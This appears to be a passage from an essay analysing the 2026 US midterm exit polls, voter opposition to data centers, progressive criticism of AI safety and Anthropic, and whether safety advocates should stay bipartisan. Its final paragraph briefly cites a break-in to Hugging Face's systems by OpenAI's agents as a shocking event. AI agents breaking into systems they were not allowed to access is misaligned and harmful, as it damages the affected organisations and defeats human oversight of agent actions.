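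Voters could also name as many issues as they liked. In Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026), 90 per cent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, compared with 89 for the cost of living, 74 for the Iran war and 73 for immigration enforcement. AI and data centers came last of the five. The percentages add up to 382, so the average voter named nearly four of the five issues. A voter who cared far more about petrol prices than about a data center could still be counted in both groups.

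The other issues divided voters in much the same way. Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026) reproduced a post saying that 62 per cent of those who called the Iran war important voted Democratic. The Washington Examiner's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026) reported that Democrats had the advantage on every issue except immigration. An AI question would therefore have stood out only if it had produced a very unusual result.

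Few surveys suggest that AI decided many votes. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) asked 3,000 midterm voters to choose the five issues that most affected their vote. Inflation came first with 60 per cent, followed by jobs and the economy with 39 per cent. Healthcare, Social Security and Medicare, corruption, and immigration each had at least 30 per cent. AI was not among these leading issues. 80,000 Hours estimated that AI was "maybe the fourth or fifth" most important cause of the backlash against Republicans, which looks too high beside these results.

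NBC also asked voters to name the most important issue facing the country. According to Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*, a Romanian news report, 39 per cent chose the economy and 32 per cent the state of democracy, with the rest choosing immigration, healthcare, foreign policy or climate. These six answers add up to 100 per cent, so AI was apparently not an option, and the results don't show how many voters would have chosen it.

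When a poll asked which party people trusted more on AI, 32 per cent chose Democrats and 23 per cent Republicans. That nine-point lead is smaller than the 14 points by which Democrats won the House vote, though the comparison is rough because people can answer "neither" in a poll but usually not on a ballot. Still, 45 per cent did not pick either party, and far fewer would be undecided if people firmly associated the issue with Democrats.

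Analysts mostly attribute the election result to causes other than AI. CBS News (2026) said economic problems hurt Republicans, and Strength In Numbers' *Trump wasn’t on the ballot, but Trumpism was* (2026) put Trump's unpopularity first among many factors. To find out whether AI also affected the result, researchers would need to interview the same voters before and after the issue became prominent, as Lenz did. They could also compare places where a company had proposed a data center with similar places where none had.

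### Data centers, jobs and catastrophe

The exit poll's phrase "AI and data centers" combines two subjects that voters may see very differently. Data centers use a great deal of electricity and often water. People living near one may worry about noise and their bills, whether or not they think a future model could escape human control.

The best evidence on what voters object to is an August 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans, which the researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Nearly two-thirds opposed building a data center in their community, including 76 per cent of Democrats, 67 per cent of independents and 52 per cent of Republicans. The researchers also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words.

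| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Environment, such as water use | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Cost of electricity and water | 10% |

Only about one respondent in eight mentioned AI itself. Some of them distrusted the companies or wanted better testing, so even fewer were thinking of a catastrophe.

Opposition to data centers also divides the parties more than support for safety rules does. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 24 points in this survey, compared with nine on Gallup's question about safety rules. An exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, the advocacy group that released the poll, has an interest in persuading Democrats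 that environmental issues win elections, but the result fits the August survey.

Democratic politicians have worked to make data centers their issue. No Democratic election advertisement between 2020 and 2024 mentioned data centers, and 659 did in this election, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report on Politico's research. The same report describes how supporters of AI regulation shifted from the abstract fear of human extinction to everyday subjects such as lost jobs, children's safety and data centers. This worked as a campaign method, but many voters heard about their electricity bills from people whose main concern was something else. Those voters may not support a law on catastrophic risk just because they voted for a candidate who does.

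Trump, on the other side, signaled his support for data centers unusually clearly. He said before the election that Americans who wanted to live in "crime-infested areas" and "squalor" should not have one. If Republicans had followed their leader as Lenz's voters did, most would have welcomed data centers, but 52 per cent said in August that they did not want one. The sample probably included only about 300 Republicans, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower. In November, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that most Republicans who had voted opposed a local data center, and that most of them still voted Republican.

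Voters also opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Almost 20 of those measures were in Ohio, which Trump won easily in 2024. Gage describes the opposition as an alliance of left-wing and pro-Trump populists against the technology industry. People seem to resist their leaders' views more when an issue affects where they live.

In the August survey, opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. This rules out the simplest explanation, that Democrats tend to dislike data centers, but not others. For example, a Republican who was losing patience with Trump might have turned against both his candidates and the data centers he praised.

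Views of data centers and AI are still connected. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. Campaigns against data centers may also slow the growth of AI by making computing power scarcer, which is one reason some safety advocates welcome them. But a better cooling system can settle a dispute over a data center's water use without making a dangerous model any safer.

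Jobs fall somewhere between the other two concerns. Amodei has warned about both unemployment and catastrophe, and Hawley has joined Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, in a bill to make large employers report the jobs they cut because of AI. But a government could respond to job losses with taxes, retraining or benefits, which the parties have disagreed about for generations. Of the three concerns, catastrophe has the fewest established party positions, and the fewest voters bring it up.

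### Criticism from the left

Many progressives are uncomfortable with AI safety, so it is not simply a progressive cause. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru and colleagues, whose paper "Stochastic Parrots" is a well-known critique of language models, objected that the letter dwelt on imagined future dangers and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later argued that effective altruism and related movements had intellectual roots in eugenics. The White House and some of the field's harshest left-wing critics both consider effective altruism a dangerous ideology, though they agree on little else.

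Democratic politicians mostly attack the industry as a whole. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had investigated Sacks, criticised Anthropic over its plan to go public. Greg Casar, who leads the House progressive caucus, said after the election that the new majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires". According to Miller and colleagues, Ed Markey of Massachusetts promised so many subpoenas that technology executives would "need to plant new forests" for the paper. Amodei is a billionaire and an AI executive, and neither Casar nor Markey made an exception in these remarks for companies that support regulation.

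Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, used technology magnates' warnings against them. In his victory speech, he said they were building bunkers while warning that their products risked human extinction. He repeated the warning and may take the danger seriously, but he gave no credit to the people who warned about it.

Some left-wing groups also spent money promoting these views. Gage calls them AI populists to distinguish them from AI safety groups such as Public First. They think the main problem is who controls AI, and they want politicians to be embarrassed to take the industry's money. Teachers' unions and AI workers fund one of these groups, Guardrails Alliance. Its general election targets included Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, who lost. A group that opposes all money from AI companies has no obvious reason to spare a candidate whom Anthropic's allies support.

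Criticism from the left counts against the claim that Anthropic is an instrument of the Democratic Party. Many progressives see the company as a rich corporation asking to be trusted with a dangerous product, which is close to what Sacks says about it. But their criticism does not show that Anthropic is politically neutral. Politicians often attack companies that mostly agree with them, and Warren has worked with Republicans on policies close to Anthropic's own, including the GAIN AI Act on chip exports, which she sponsored with Jim Banks of Indiana.

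### Bipartisan or Democratic?

Safety advocates disagree about what to do with a Congress that Democrats control and a president who can veto its bills. Public First wants to keep working with both parties. Brad Carson, its Democratic co-founder, told Miller and colleagues that voters' interest in AI safety would force politicians in both parties to take a critical position on technology by 2028. The AI populists want Democrats to claim the issue as their own and become the party that stands up to the industry.

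The populists can point to the November elections, in which most of the Democrats whom Public First supported won and most of the Republicans lost, so its support for Republicans gained it few allies in the next Congress. Democrats will choose the committee chairs in January, and they can hold hearings and demand documents without Republican votes. 80,000 Hours suggests asking companies under oath about the models they are training and any safety tests they have not published. Advocates who keep their distance from Democrats to look balanced might waste two years in which they could learn a good deal.

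Democrats also have their own reasons to act. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser who works for the progressive group Groundwork Collective, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than the industry's spending. If he is right, some Republicans may support rules because their voters want them, even without a special effort to keep the cause bipartisan. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's slogan of beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to.

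The main argument for staying bipartisan is the veto. Overriding one would require 11 Republican senators, however strongly Democrats supported the bill, and a bill that Republicans see as an attack on Trump would probably lose the few Republican supporters it has. 80,000 Hours recommends starting with measures that are already popular in both parties, such as tighter chip controls, rules to stop foreign governments from stealing models, and perhaps protection for whistleblowers. It admits that these would fall well short of slowing down the most advanced AI, which it thinks is necessary.

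Climate policy shows both the benefit and the risk of relying on one party. In 2022 Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without a single Republican vote. Three years later Republicans cut short many of its tax credits in the same budget law from which the Senate removed the AI moratorium. By acting alone, Democrats got a law that bipartisan efforts had failed to produce for decades, but it was easy to undo once they lost power. A safety rule that companies dislike would have fewer defenders than subsidies, which are popular with the companies that receive them.

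Merkley and Stecula's findings suggest that Republicans turned against climate policy because they kept hearing about it from Democrats. If so, hearings led by Markey and Casar could do more to make AI safety partisan than Sacks has. Republican voters already worry about AI, so Democrats have more to gain by letting Hawley, Bannon or a Republican governor make the case to them than by making it themselves. Advocates can accept Democratic help with investigations and still refuse to promote a bill until it has a Republican sponsor. That would delay some bills, and people who expect dangerous systems within a year or two may not think they can wait.

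80,000 Hours guesses that Trump or a large majority in Congress would support strict rules only after another event at least as shocking as the break-in to Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents. In Zaller's terms, nearly everyone would receive the news, but whether Republicans accepted the case for regulation might depend on which politicians they had already heard making it.
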